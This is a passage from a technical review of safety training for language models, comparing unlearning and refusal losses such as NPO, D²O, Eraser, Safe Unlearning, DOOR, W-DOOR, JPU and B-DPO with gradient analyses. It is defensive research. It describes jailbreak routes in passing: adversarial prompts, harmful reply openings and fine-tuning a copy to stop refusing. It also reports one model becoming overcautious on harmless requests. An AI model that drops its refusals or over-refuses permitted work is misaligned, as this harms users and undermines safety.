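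Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* that unlearning alone leaves a model unable to handle harmful questions properly. They therefore add refusals to the training, and ordinary conversations so that the model does not start refusing everything. DOOR also trains on refusals, while Duan and colleagues tried to train with harmful examples alone.

Duan and colleagues examined datasets in which people compare two answers and mark the better one. The preferred answers were often barely safer than the rejected ones, and some were toxic, so direct preference optimization (DPO) on this data would partly teach the model to be harmful. The rejected answers were more reliable as examples of what to avoid. But DPO without the preferred answers has the same loss as negative preference optimization (NPO), apart from a constant, and the researchers expected training with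 that loss to damage the model.

Their alternative, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), has the model write its own acceptable answers. For each prompt $x$, the model generates $K$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_K$, with instructions that include appeals to behave morally. Training then raises the average log-probability of these answers relative to the reference model and lowers that of the harmful one. With $r(y)$ as defined above and the settings in the main experiments, the loss is

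$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D}^2\text{O}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log r(y_i) - \log r(y^h)\Big]\Big)$$

The self-generated answers are text that the model already writes fluently, so raising their probability counteracts the drift that unlearning causes. Averaging over 11 of them also limits the damage if one is harmful.

Duan and colleagues trained versions of Alpaca-7B with and without parts of the method. Two separate models scored the answers for harmfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 judged how often each version beat the original Alpaca in both respects.

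| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| Harmful answers only, NPO-like loss | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| DPO with self-generated answers | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| D²O without the instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

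The NPO-like loss reduced harmfulness far more than gradient ascent did, but it also reduced helpfulness somewhat. Adding anchors reduced harmfulness much further, and the MMLU score stayed at 38.66. The scoring models were trained on the same data collection that the training prompts came from, which may make the results look better than they are, but GPT-4 ranked the main methods in the same order.

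When the model wrote the anchors without the special instructions, nearly all of D²O's improvement disappeared, as the last row shows. D²O therefore still requires good answers, even though humans don't have to write them. For harmful requests, plain refusals are easier to produce than these anchors.

### Where the harmful answers come from

All of these losses require examples of harmful answers to train against, and an aligned model will not readily write them. Duan and colleagues took theirs from an existing dataset. Zhang, Yang and colleagues generated theirs with a public "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B, which someone had modified to stop refusing, and checked the answers by hand.

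Zhao and colleagues instead made a non-refusing copy of the model they wanted to protect. They fine-tuned the copy on 110 harmful examples from HEx-PHI, ten for each category of harm. The copy then answered 400 harmful requests, 220 of them from HEx-PHI and 180 from SORRY-Bench, another public set of unsafe instructions. The original model wrote refusals to the same requests. The researchers reviewed every pair and regenerated the bad ones. Using a fine-tuning attack to prepare a defence makes sense because the copy's answers should resemble what the protected model would write if its refusals failed.

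Training against harmful answers from other sources may not suppress the ones the model itself would give. Suppose the protected model would explain a harmful procedure in a numbered list, but the training answer is a chatty paragraph that it would almost never produce. Lowering the probability of the paragraph does not necessarily lower that of the list. NPO does not weaken the updates at first, because $r$ measures change since the start of training and so begins at 1, however improbable the paragraph was. Squeezing is also strongest when the training answer is unlikely, and it moves probability towards the model's most likely output. That output is probably a refusal after a plain request, but it could be the numbered list after the opening words of a harmful answer.

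*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds a related problem in DPO for models that process images and text. In these models, squeezing arises when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", one to which the model already assigns a low probability. This suggests that a trainer should check how probable the harmful answers are before using them as rejected answers.

Such a check on Zhang, Yang and colleagues' data is reassuring. Perplexity is low when a model finds a text predictable, and is 1 when it predicts every token with certainty. A version of Mistral 7B with no safety defence had a perplexity of 1.84 on the uncensored Llama's answers to harmful requests outside the training set. This corresponds to a typical token probability of about 54%, so Llama's wording was already fairly predictable to Mistral. After training with unlearning, refusals and a retain loss, Mistral's perplexity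 on those answers rose to about 763,000. Its attack success rate on the plain requests, as judged by a trained classifier, fell from 67% to 1%. Mistral wrote its own answers in that test, so the effect was not confined to Llama's phrasing, though the refusal training was partly responsible.

*Eraser* (2024) goes further and claims that general answers related to harmful requests are enough to reduce the success of adversarial prompts, even if those answers don't contain the model's own harmful knowledge. If this holds up, close matching matters less than Zhao and colleagues' procedure implies, at least for attacks through the prompt.

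### A failed attempt to use NPO

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to respond to a disguised harmful request as they would to the plain version. They tried NPO as a comparison because it had done well in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025), although that study's own method had done better. NPO performed poorly on their benchmarks even "after much tuning", and they left it out of their results.

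The report appeared in October 2025 and covers a wider range of models than the earlier work, from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it is only one paragraph in an appendix and gives no numbers, so a reader can't tell whether NPO damaged the models or left them vulnerable, or whether it failed on all of them.

NPO may have failed because Irpan and colleagues used the variant "w/o safe set". The safe data in Yousefpour and colleagues' method consists of harmless prompts with answers and harmful prompts with refusals, so this variant probably had neither a retain loss nor refusals to learn from. To save memory, Irpan and colleagues also updated only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and not the feed-forward layers. This may have made unlearning harder, but their other methods worked under the same restriction.

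One of those was DPO, which trained the model to prefer its refusal of the plain request over its compliance with the disguised one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reduced the attack success rate on one set of disguised requests from 67.8% to 3.5%, as judged by another copy of Gemini. It also made the model much more cautious. On one of the two tests, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it answered fell from 98.1% to 63.8%. Irpan and colleagues included no training examples to prevent over-refusal and expect that adding some would help.

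## How are refusal and unlearning put into one loss?

A combined loss is a sum with one term for each goal, and every update follows the gradient of the whole sum. This kind of defence needs a term that lowers the probability of harmful answers, a term that trains refusals, and a term that protects general ability. *Eraser* points out that unlearning is a much easier objective than preserving what a model can do, so an unrestrained unlearning term soon dominates the sum. The main designs differ in how they restrain the unlearning term and in whether the refusal term teaches the model anything new.

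### Eraser: unlearning up to a threshold

Eraser starts from a model that already refuses plain harmful requests. In the experiments this was Llama-2-7b-Chat, and the harmful answers came from a public uncensored model, which responded to the 520 requests in AdvBench. The unlearning term is gradient ascent with one change. In every epoch the training program surrounds each request $x$ with fresh random text, to imitate the padding in many adversarial prompts. With $T(x)$ for the padded request, the term is the average log-probability per token of the harmful answer:

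$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y^h|}\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^h_t \mid T(x), y^h_{<t})\right]$$

The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Eraser}} = \max\big(0,\; \gamma + \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{know}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}$$

where the threshold $\gamma$ is 2 in the main experiments.

While the average log-probability of the harmful answers' tokens is above −2 (a typical token probability of about 13.5%), the first term has the same gradient as gradient ascent. Below −2, the maximum sets the term to zero, so it has no gradient and only the other two terms affect the updates. If those updates push the average back above −2, the unlearning resumes.

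The published formula adds up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, but the threshold makes sense only for an average. A 100-token answer in which every token has a probability of 90% would have a total of −10.5, far below the threshold of −2, so the unlearning would never start.

The researchers kept training on the other two terms after the threshold so that the model could recover what the unlearning had damaged. When they tried thresholds from 1 to 5, general ability recovered fully only at 1 and 2.

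The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{know}}$ deals with a particular side effect. After gradient ascent on bomb-making answers, Llama-2 could no longer list the ordinary uses of potassium nitrate, which is also a fertiliser and a food preservative. Eraser therefore builds a set of harmless questions around the things that the harmful answers mention. GPT-3.5 Turbo extracts their names, one of ten templates turns each name into a question, such as what the thing is used for, and the original model writes the answer. With $x'$ for such a question and $y'$ for its answer, the term is

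$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{know}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x', y'_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x', y'_{<t})\big)\right]$$

which penalises any difference between the new model's predictions and the original's. The refusal term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}$ has the same form, but its examples are the harmful requests together with the original model's refusals.

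Both terms are zero at the start, when the two models are identical, and they can't go lower. Eraser's refusal term can therefore only preserve existing refusals. It also uses the plain requests without the random padding, so nothing in the loss directly rewards refusing a disguised request. Any refusal of disguised requests has to carry over from the plain ones once the harmful answer has become unlikely.

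Like the harmless questions, the refusal examples help preserve the model's general ability. Average accuracy on seven general tests was 63.76% with the full loss, 63.43% without the harmless questions, and 62.24% with neither of the two preserving terms.

### Safe Unlearning: teaching the refusal

Zhang, Yang and colleagues present their combination, Safe Unlearning, as a light extension of NPO. It gives the refusal term more to do. With $r(y^h)$ for the harmful answer's probability relative to the reference model, and $a$ and $b$ for adjustable weights, the loss is

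$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SU}} = -a\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(-\beta \log r(y^h)\big) \;-\; b\,\mathbb{E}\log \pi_\theta(y^s \mid x) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')$$

The first term lowers the probability of the harmful answer, and as in NPO, its gradient shrinks as that probability falls. The second is ordinary refusal training on the safe answer $y^s$. The third is a retain loss on 1,000 harmless conversations from a public dataset. GPT-4o wrote refusals that explain their reasons for 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful behaviours.

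Unlike Eraser's comparison with the original model, cross-entropy on written refusals can teach a model to refuse requests it used to answer. This matters for a model like the Mistral 7B in these experiments, which complied with most plain harmful requests before training.

The first term differs from NPO by a constant. NPO has a factor of $2/\beta$ in front, and Safe Unlearning has only $a$. The gradient of the Safe Unlearning term is

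$$a\,\beta\,\frac{r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^h \mid x)$$

so at the start of training, when $r = 1$, its strength is $a\beta/2$. With $a = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, that is a quarter of NPO's. A trainer who changes $\beta$ therefore changes the strength of the unlearning as well as how quickly it fades, unless $a$ changes to compensate.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed the added loss terms one at a time. Without the refusal term, both of their models answered harmful requests with meaningless repetition such as "useruseruser". Without the retain loss, general performance fell significantly.

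An unlearning loss whose gradient fades as training proceeds can still produce severe unlearning. Eraser's threshold of −2 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4 on the harmful answers, while Safe Unlearning raised Mistral's to 763,000. The models, answers and refusal terms differ, but those differences can't easily explain such a large gap.

The training set contains no adversarial prompts and no harmful openings. Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue that it doesn't need them, because the harmful answers to differently disguised requests are much alike. Lowering the probability of those answers should therefore protect against many disguises at once. The refusal term only covers refusals that begin the reply to a plain request, so the defence depends mostly on the unlearning term when an attacker has disguised the request or started the reply.

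### DOOR: refusing from inside a harmful answer

DOOR fills that gap with prefix augmentation, which trains the model to refuse after the opening words of a harmful answer. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \pi_\theta(y^s \mid x, y^h_{<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\log r(y^h)\big)\Big]$$

where $y^h_{<k}$ is the opening of the harmful answer, up to but not including token $k$. The training program picks $k$ at random for each example, up to a fixed maximum. The first term is refusal training and the second is NPO, with its usual constant. Zhao and colleagues then mix in a retain loss on harmless examples:

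$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the refusal and unlearning terms each have weight 0.2, and the retain loss has weight 0.8. Qi and colleagues used the same $\alpha$ for prefix augmentation, so DOOR is close to their loss with NPO added. One difference is that Qi and colleagues chose $k$ so that half of their refusal examples had no harmful opening, whereas DOOR's formula gives nearly every example one. Both methods start from models that already refuse plain requests, so DOOR can train mostly on the harder case of refusing after a harmful opening.

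The two safety terms complement each other. NPO makes a harmful answer to the plain request less likely from the first word on. The refusal term makes the model more likely to switch to a refusal after it has begun a harmful reply. Neither term simulates an attacker's update, so the loss does not directly reward resistance to later fine-tuning.

### The argument against DPO

DPO already uses a safe answer and a harmful answer to the same request, so it might seem to do both jobs. Zhao and colleagues argue that it does one of them badly, and their argument rests on its gradient. Write $r_s$ and $r_h$ for the probabilities of the safe and harmful answers relative to the reference model. An update on the DPO loss for one example, $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma(\beta\log r_s - \beta\log r_h)$, moves the weights in the direction

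$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = m\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^s \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^h \mid x)\big], \qquad m = \frac{r_h^\beta}{r_s^\beta + r_h^\beta}$$

The first term in the bracket raises the probability of the refusal, and the second lowers the probability of the harmful answer. The multiplier $m$ scales both terms. It starts at 0.5 and depends only on the ratio of $r_s$ to $r_h$, so it shrinks as the gap between the two answers widens, whatever caused the gap.

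Suppose $\beta = 0.5$, and training has made the refusal ten times more likely than in the reference model and the harmful answer ten times less likely. The ratio is 100, its square root is 10, and $m = 1/11$, or about 0.09. By then, DPO has lost more than four fifths of its initial push on the refusal. This happens early for long answers, because a 100-token refusal becomes ten times more likely if each token's probability rises by only about 2.3%.

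The same value of 0.09 arises if the refusal has become ten times less likely and the harmful answer a thousand times less likely. DPO rewards the gap between the two, which can widen even as the refusal becomes less likely, provided the harmful answer is suppressed more. For example, Zhao and colleagues report that when the reply already contained a harmful opening, their DPO-trained model gave the tokens of the safe answer a lower average log-probability than the original model did.

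To compare DOOR on equal terms, leave out the harmful opening and differentiate the two parts of its loss. The refusal part is $-\log\pi_\theta(y^s \mid x)$, so its update direction is simply $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^s \mid x)$, with a multiplier of 1. The unlearning part contributes NPO's gradient, with its usual multiplier. Together they give

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^s \mid x) - w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^h \mid x), \qquad w = \frac{2r_h^\beta}{1 + r_h^\beta}$$

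The table gives the multipliers at $\beta = 0.5$.

| Refusal, relative to the reference model | Harmful answer, relative to the reference model | DPO, both answers ($m$) | DOOR, refusal | DOOR, harmful answer ($w$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times likelier | 10 times less likely | 0.09 | 1 | 0.48 |
| unchanged | 100 times less likely | 0.09 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 10 times less likely | 1,000 times less likely | 0.09 | 1 | 0.06 |

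DOOR separates the two jobs. Progress on the harmful answer weakens the unlearning term and leaves the multiplier on the refusal alone.

The preprint prints a slightly different gradient for DOOR. It omits the factor of 2 from NPO, so the multiplier on the harmful answer is half what it should be. In one line, the denominator also has $r_h$ instead of $r_h^\beta$, and the preprint wrongly carries over a factor of $1/\beta$ from the DPO calculation. These errors don't affect the multiplier of 1 on the refusal, but they do affect the claim about unfamiliar inputs, discussed below.

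The argument against DPO is weaker when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, a ratio of 100 between the two answers gives $m = 0.39$, not far below the initial 0.5. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that DPO with a small $\beta$ reduces the probability of harmful answers so much that they count it as an unlearning method. A trainer can therefore delay the fading by lowering $\beta$, but DPO can still make the refusal less likely.

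The two losses also differ in overall strength. The DPO loss in Zhao and colleagues' paper lacks the factor $1/\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.5$ its initial push on the refusal is 0.25, compared with 1 for DOOR. Both are added to the same retain loss, weighted at 0.8. If the code follows the printed formulas, their DPO model received a weaker safety signal from the first update, before any fading. A comparison at equal initial strength would show how much of DOOR's advantage comes from separating the two terms.

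### Is the push on the refusal constant?

Zhao and colleagues say that DOOR's effective learning rate for the refusal is always 1, and that this allows a constant and sustained increase in the refusal's probability. The rate is constant, but it multiplies a cross-entropy gradient that shrinks as the model learns. For a one-token refusal, the gradient on the token's score falls from 0.99 when the token's probability is 1% to 0.01 when it is 99%.

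The DPO loss pushes less as the gap between the refusal and the harmful continuation widens relative to the reference model, while the cross-entropy loss pushes less only as the refusal itself becomes likely. For example, suppose a reply already contains a harmful opening, and the reference model would switch to a refusal with a probability of 0.1%. Training raises this to 1% and makes the harmful continuation ten times less likely. DPO's push on the refusal's score is then down to 0.09, even though the model still refuses only once in a hundred replies, whereas the cross-entropy push is 0.99.

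For a plain request that the model already refuses 99% of the time, DPO has the larger push instead. Its push starts at 0.5 however likely the refusal is, while the cross-entropy push is 0.01. DOOR's advantage over DPO should therefore be greatest after harmful openings, and prefix augmentation supplies those examples.

Zhao and colleagues trained with AdamW, which divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If all the gradients shrank together, AdamW would largely cancel the shrinkage. A fading multiplier is a problem mainly because the retain loss doesn't fade with it, so the harmless examples increasingly determine the direction of the updates.

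Prefix augmentation also weakens the unlearning term. When the model learns to switch to a refusal after the first ten words of a harmful answer, the eleventh harmful word must become less likely, because the probabilities of all possible next words sum to one. The refusal term therefore lowers the probability of the harmful answer at many positions, which reduces $r_h$ and with it the multiplier $w$. If training halves the probability of the harmful continuation at each of 20 positions, the whole answer becomes about a million times less likely, and at $\beta = 0.5$ the unlearning term has only 0.2% of its initial strength. If prefix training works quickly, NPO may contribute little after the early updates. Measuring what the unlearning adds requires a comparison with the same refusal training without the NPO term.

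### The claim about unfamiliar inputs

Zhao and colleagues claim a second advantage for DOOR, that its gradient may help the model generalise to inputs unlike those in training, including new adversarial prompts. The reasoning treats each answer as a single token. Let $z_v$ be the score of token $v$ before the software converts scores to probabilities. The log-probability of a token has the gradient

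$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi(v) = \nabla_\theta z_v - \sum_u \pi(u)\,\nabla_\theta z_u$$

in which the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In DPO, one answer's gradient is subtracted from the other's, and the sums cancel, leaving $m\,(\nabla_\theta z_s - \nabla_\theta z_h)$. DPO thus puts no direct pressure on the scores of any other output, and these may drift upwards if they happen to share features with the refusal. In DOOR the two multipliers differ, so part of the sum survives:

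$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \nabla_\theta z_s - w\,\nabla_\theta z_h - (1-w)\sum_u \pi(u)\,\nabla_\theta z_u$$

The last term lowers every output's score in proportion to its probability. Zhao and colleagues see it as regularisation, which can keep a model from fitting its training examples too closely.

This conjecture comes from the gradient and has several weaknesses. With the factor of 2 restored, $1-w$ equals $(1-r_h^\beta)/(1+r_h^\beta)$, which is zero at the start of training, compared with 0.5 in the printed version. The restraint is therefore absent during the first updates, when the model changes most, and appears only as the harmful answer becomes unlikely.

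Plain refusal training, with no unlearning, contains the same sum at full strength because $w = 0$. If this term were what made DOOR generalise, plain refusal training would generalise at least as well, and adding NPO would reduce the benefit.

The cancellation in DPO also requires both answers to have the same preceding text. Answers of many tokens share that text only until they diverge, usually at the first word. After that, each answer has its own context and its own sum, so the sums no longer cancel. They don't cancel in DOOR either when the refusal follows a harmful opening.

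Finally, the argument moves from unfamiliar answers to unfamiliar prompts, but the sum covers only other answers to a request in the training set. Whether lowering their scores helps with a new request depends on how updates on one prompt affect predictions on another, which the formula doesn't describe. Tests on new prompts could support the claim that DOOR generalises, but they wouldn't show that this term is the reason.

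### What DOOR trains on

DOOR needs little data. It uses 400 harmful requests, four from each of SORRY-Bench's 45 categories and 20 from each of HEx-PHI's 11. HEx-PHI has 330 requests in total, which equals the 220 used here plus the 110 used to train the non-refusing copy. This is consistent with no overlap between the two groups, which would mean the copy answered only requests it had not trained on.

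They also leave no HEx-PHI requests for testing. Qi and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both used HEx-PHI to measure the damage from fine-tuning. Repeating those measurements on a DOOR model would test it on questions for which it, or the copy that supplied its data, was already trained with answers.

For the retain loss, Zhao and colleagues drew 400 examples at random from a cleaned version of Alpaca. DOOR's retain loss teaches the model to imitate the answers in this dataset, whereas Eraser's preserves the original model's own predictions. DOOR's retain loss can therefore change the model even before any unlearning has taken place. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 100 Alpaca examples alone were enough to remove most refusals from a DPO-aligned model. DOOR gives the same kind of data four times the weight of either safety term, but the refusal examples are present throughout the run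 and can offset the effect of the Alpaca data.

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-It this way for ten epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. They cut every text off at 512 tokens, so the training did not cover the rest of longer harmful answers.

### Finding the weak points during training

Eraser, Safe Unlearning and DOOR all use a set of harmful answers chosen before training starts. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) argue in *JPU* that a fixed set leaves gaps. In a model trained with Eraser, they compared the weights that mattered most for plain harmful requests with those that mattered most for successful adversarial prompts. The two groups overlapped very little in the middle layers, but the routes that information took through the network converged towards the final layers, and both ended in harmful output. The unlearning had apparently acted on one route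 and left others open.

Their method, Jailbreak Path Unlearning (JPU), searches for the open routes as training proceeds. It begins with about 200 adversarial prompts from published attacks and repeats three steps:

1. It tests a batch of prompts on the current model by computing the loss of a standard refusal. Prompts with a loss above 0.5 still work as attacks, so the program keeps them and generates variants. It discards the rest.
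2. It traces which connections in the feed-forward layers contribute most to an agreeable first word in the reply. It subtracts their contribution on harmless prompts, and marks the small share of connections with the highest remaining scores as the jailbreak path.
3. It updates the model to refuse those prompts, and applies the safety gradient only to the marked connections.

With $\mathcal{B}$ for the current batch of working attacks, the loss is

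$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JPU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{B}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(x) + 4\,d(H(x), H_{\text{safe}})\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term rewards a standard refusal. The second term measures the distance $d$ between the model's internal state $H(x)$ on the attack and an average state $H_{\text{safe}}$ from safe examples. The retain loss updates all the weights, so harmless examples can still change connections outside the path.

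No term in this sum lowers the probability of a particular harmful answer. Wang and colleagues call the method unlearning because it redirects the routes to harmful output, but the loss is refusal training with a constraint on internal states. The method adds examples matched to the model's current weaknesses, though so far only to weaknesses involving prompts. Wang and colleagues say they have not yet included attacks that manipulate the model's parameters, a category that includes fine-tuning attacks.

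### Repairing DPO instead of splitting it

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's single comparison and change the balance inside it. They suspect that a model overfits whichever of the two answers it already understands better. As a measure of understanding they use mutual information, the amount by which seeing the request reduces the model's average uncertainty about the next token of the answer. With $I_s$ and $I_h$ for the mutual information of the safe and harmful answers, Balanced DPO (B-DPO) assigns the weights

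$$\lambda_s = \frac{2I_h^{1.5}}{I_s^{1.5}+I_h^{1.5}}, \qquad \lambda_h = \frac{2I_s^{1.5}}{I_s^{1.5}+I_h^{1.5}}$$

and inserts them into the comparison:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\lambda_s\log r_s - \beta\lambda_h\log r_h\big)$$

The weights always add up to 2, and the answer with the higher mutual information gets the smaller weight. For example, if the refusal has twice the mutual information of the harmful answer, $\lambda_s$ is about 0.52 and $\lambda_h$ is about 1.48.

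These weights would also alter the overall size of the gradient. To prevent that, Zhao, Wang and colleagues multiply the loss by a scaling factor that they treat as a constant when differentiating:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{B-DPO}} = \frac{\sigma(\beta\log r_h - \beta\log r_s)}{\sigma(\beta\lambda_h\log r_h - \beta\lambda_s\log r_s)}\;\tilde{\mathcal{L}}$$

The denominator cancels the multiplier that $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}$ would have had, and the numerator is DPO's own multiplier $m$. Apart from a constant $\beta$, the update direction is

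$$m\,\big[\lambda_s\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^s \mid x) - \lambda_h\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^h \mid x)\big]$$

The fading that DOOR's designers object to therefore remains. In the earlier example, where $m$ is 0.09, a refusal with a weight of 0.52 receives a push of only about 0.05.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that on harmful requests their models tended to have higher mutual information with the safe answers. The two papers recommend opposite changes for this case. B-DPO weakens the push toward the refusal and strengthens the push against the harmful answer, whereas DOOR was designed to strengthen the refusal. Differences in training data may explain part of the disagreement. B-DPO trains on 20,000 preference pairs, half of them for harmless requests and none with harmful openings, while DOOR concentrates on refusing partway through a harmful answer.

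B-DPO's tests include DPO and three of its variants but not DOOR, so they don't show whether B-DPO or DOOR repairs DPO better. One of the variants, CPO, is relevant to DOOR's argument because it adds the ordinary log-likelihood of the preferred answer to a preference loss, which keeps pushing up the probability of the refusal. CPO was safer than DPO in only one of twelve comparisons, which covered three models on four safety tests. CPO also drops the reference model, which may have caused the poor results, but they don't support the idea that continuing to push up the preferred answer's probability is enough to repair DPO.

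## How does W-DOOR decide which tokens of a refusal matter most?

In a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that request", the word "cannot" conveys most of the refusal, and much of the rest is politeness or grammar. DOOR's refusal term counts the loss on every token equally. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a second version, weighted DOOR (W-DOOR), which multiplies each token's loss by a weight that depends on how much more likely the token became when they aligned a copy of the model with DPO.

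### What filler words cost

Some filler costs almost nothing. After "I am unable", nearly any model predicts "to", so that word produces a tiny gradient.

Weighting every token equally wastes training on words that are hard to predict for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose a model has begun a harmful answer, and the training example requires it to continue "I cannot assist with that". The model gives "cannot" a probability of 1%, because it was likely to continue the harmful answer. It gives "assist" a probability of 25%, because "help", "provide" and "fulfil" would also fit. The gradient on a token's score has size $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability, so it is 0.99 for "cannot" and 0.75 for "assist". Equal weighting therefore trains the choice of synonym about three quarters as hard as the decision to refuse, and a long refusal contains many such choices.

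*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) also argues that treating all tokens equally weakens supervision on the few that determine whether an answer is safe.

### From two probabilities to a weight

With $w_t$ for the weight on token $t$ of the safe answer, the W-DOOR loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{W-DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(y^s_t \mid x, y^h_{<k}, y^s_{<t}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\log r(y^h)\big)\Big]$$

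The unlearning term is the same as in DOOR. For each token of the refusal, let $p^*$ be its probability in the DPO-aligned model and $p_{\text{ref}}$ its probability in the reference model, given the same preceding text. Then

$$w_t = \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{p^*}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right) = \left(\frac{p^*}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a positive number that the trainer chooses. A token that DPO made more likely gets a weight above 1, and a token that DPO made less likely gets a weight below 1.

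The proxy reward is $\log(p^*/p_{\text{ref}})$, and the only additional model to train is the DPO-aligned one. Zhao and colleagues mention training a proxy reward model in their introduction, but their formulas don't include a separate network that reads an answer and scores its safety.

A log-ratio can serve as a reward because of the problem that DPO solves. Suppose each possible next token $v$ has a reward $R(v)$, and a trainer wants the model with the highest average reward after subtracting $\tau$ times its KL divergence from the reference model. The solution is

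$$\pi(v) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\exp\big(R(v)/\tau\big)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. DPO solves a problem of this kind for whole answers, with $\beta$ in place of $\tau$. Working backwards from a DPO-aligned model therefore gives a reward of $\log(p^*/p_{\text{ref}})$, up to a scale and a constant. To train a model towards the solution using tokens drawn from the reference model, a trainer can multiply each token's cross-entropy loss by $\exp(R/\tau)$, which is W-DOOR's weight.

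The table works this out for two tokens with invented probabilities. Zhao and colleagues used $\tau = 5$ for their main results.

| | "cannot" | A filler word |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the DPO-aligned model | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability in the reference model | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Proxy reward | 4.38 | −0.22 |
| Weight at $\tau = 5$ | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| Weight at $\tau = 1$ | 80 | 0.8 |

At $\tau = 5$, the adjustment is mild. In a 30-token refusal with one "cannot" and 29 filler words like the one above, "cannot" has 8% of the total weight, compared with 3% under equal weighting. At $\tau = 1$, it has 78%.

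### What τ trades off

Putting the proxy reward into the solution above gives probabilities proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-1/\tau}\,(p^*)^{1/\tau}$, a blend of the reference model and the DPO-aligned model. At $\tau = 1$, the blend is the DPO-aligned model. As $\tau$ grows, the blend approaches the reference model and every weight approaches 1, so W-DOOR approaches DOOR.

A small $\tau$ concentrates training on the tokens that DPO changed most, but it also magnifies mistakes in the proxy reward. If DPO made a filler word 20 times more likely, that word would have a weight of 20 at $\tau = 1$ and 1.8 at $\tau = 5$. A small $\tau$ also changes the balance of the loss. In the 30-token refusal above, the weights add to about 103 at $\tau = 1$, so unless the trainer rescales them, the refusal term has more than three times its usual weight relative to unlearning and the retain loss.

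The derivation assumes that the training tokens are sampled from the reference model's own predictions, so "cannot" would appear only once in a hundred samples. In W-DOOR the refusal is a fixed text that always contains "cannot". When the same token always follows a given context, its loss is lowest at a probability of 100%, whatever positive weight multiplies it. The weights therefore affect only how quickly each token's probability approaches 100% and how much the token counts against the other terms of the loss. Over ten epochs on 400 requests, the difference from the derivation may not be large.

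### A reward from the method that DOOR was meant to replace

W-DOOR takes its token weights from a DPO model, although its designers argue that DPO is bad at teaching refusals. A DPO model could learn refusals too weakly and still show which tokens matter, because the weights depend on how the model's changes are distributed among the tokens.

But DPO tends to make safe answers less likely after a harmful opening, which is where W-DOOR needs its weights. A model with this fault has a negative proxy reward there on average, so a typical weight would be below 1. "Cannot" might still get more weight than the words around it, but the refusal term as a whole would be weaker after a harmful opening than it is in DOOR.

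DPO also doesn't encourage a sensible distribution of reward among tokens, because its loss depends only on the total log-ratio of each answer. If that total is 5 for a 20-token refusal, the loss is the same whether "cannot" accounts for all of it or each token contributes 0.25. The training data doesn't identify the important words, so the distribution depends on what is easiest to change in the network.

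That may be why the proxy reward is imperfect in practice. Zhao and colleagues mapped it token by token and reported that the maps were noisy, meaning some tokens receive weights unrelated to their importance for the refusal. They also suggest that the weighting may help partly by reducing the influence of unimportant tokens, which a noisy reward could do reasonably well if it correctly identifies most of them.

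### Changing the weights made little difference

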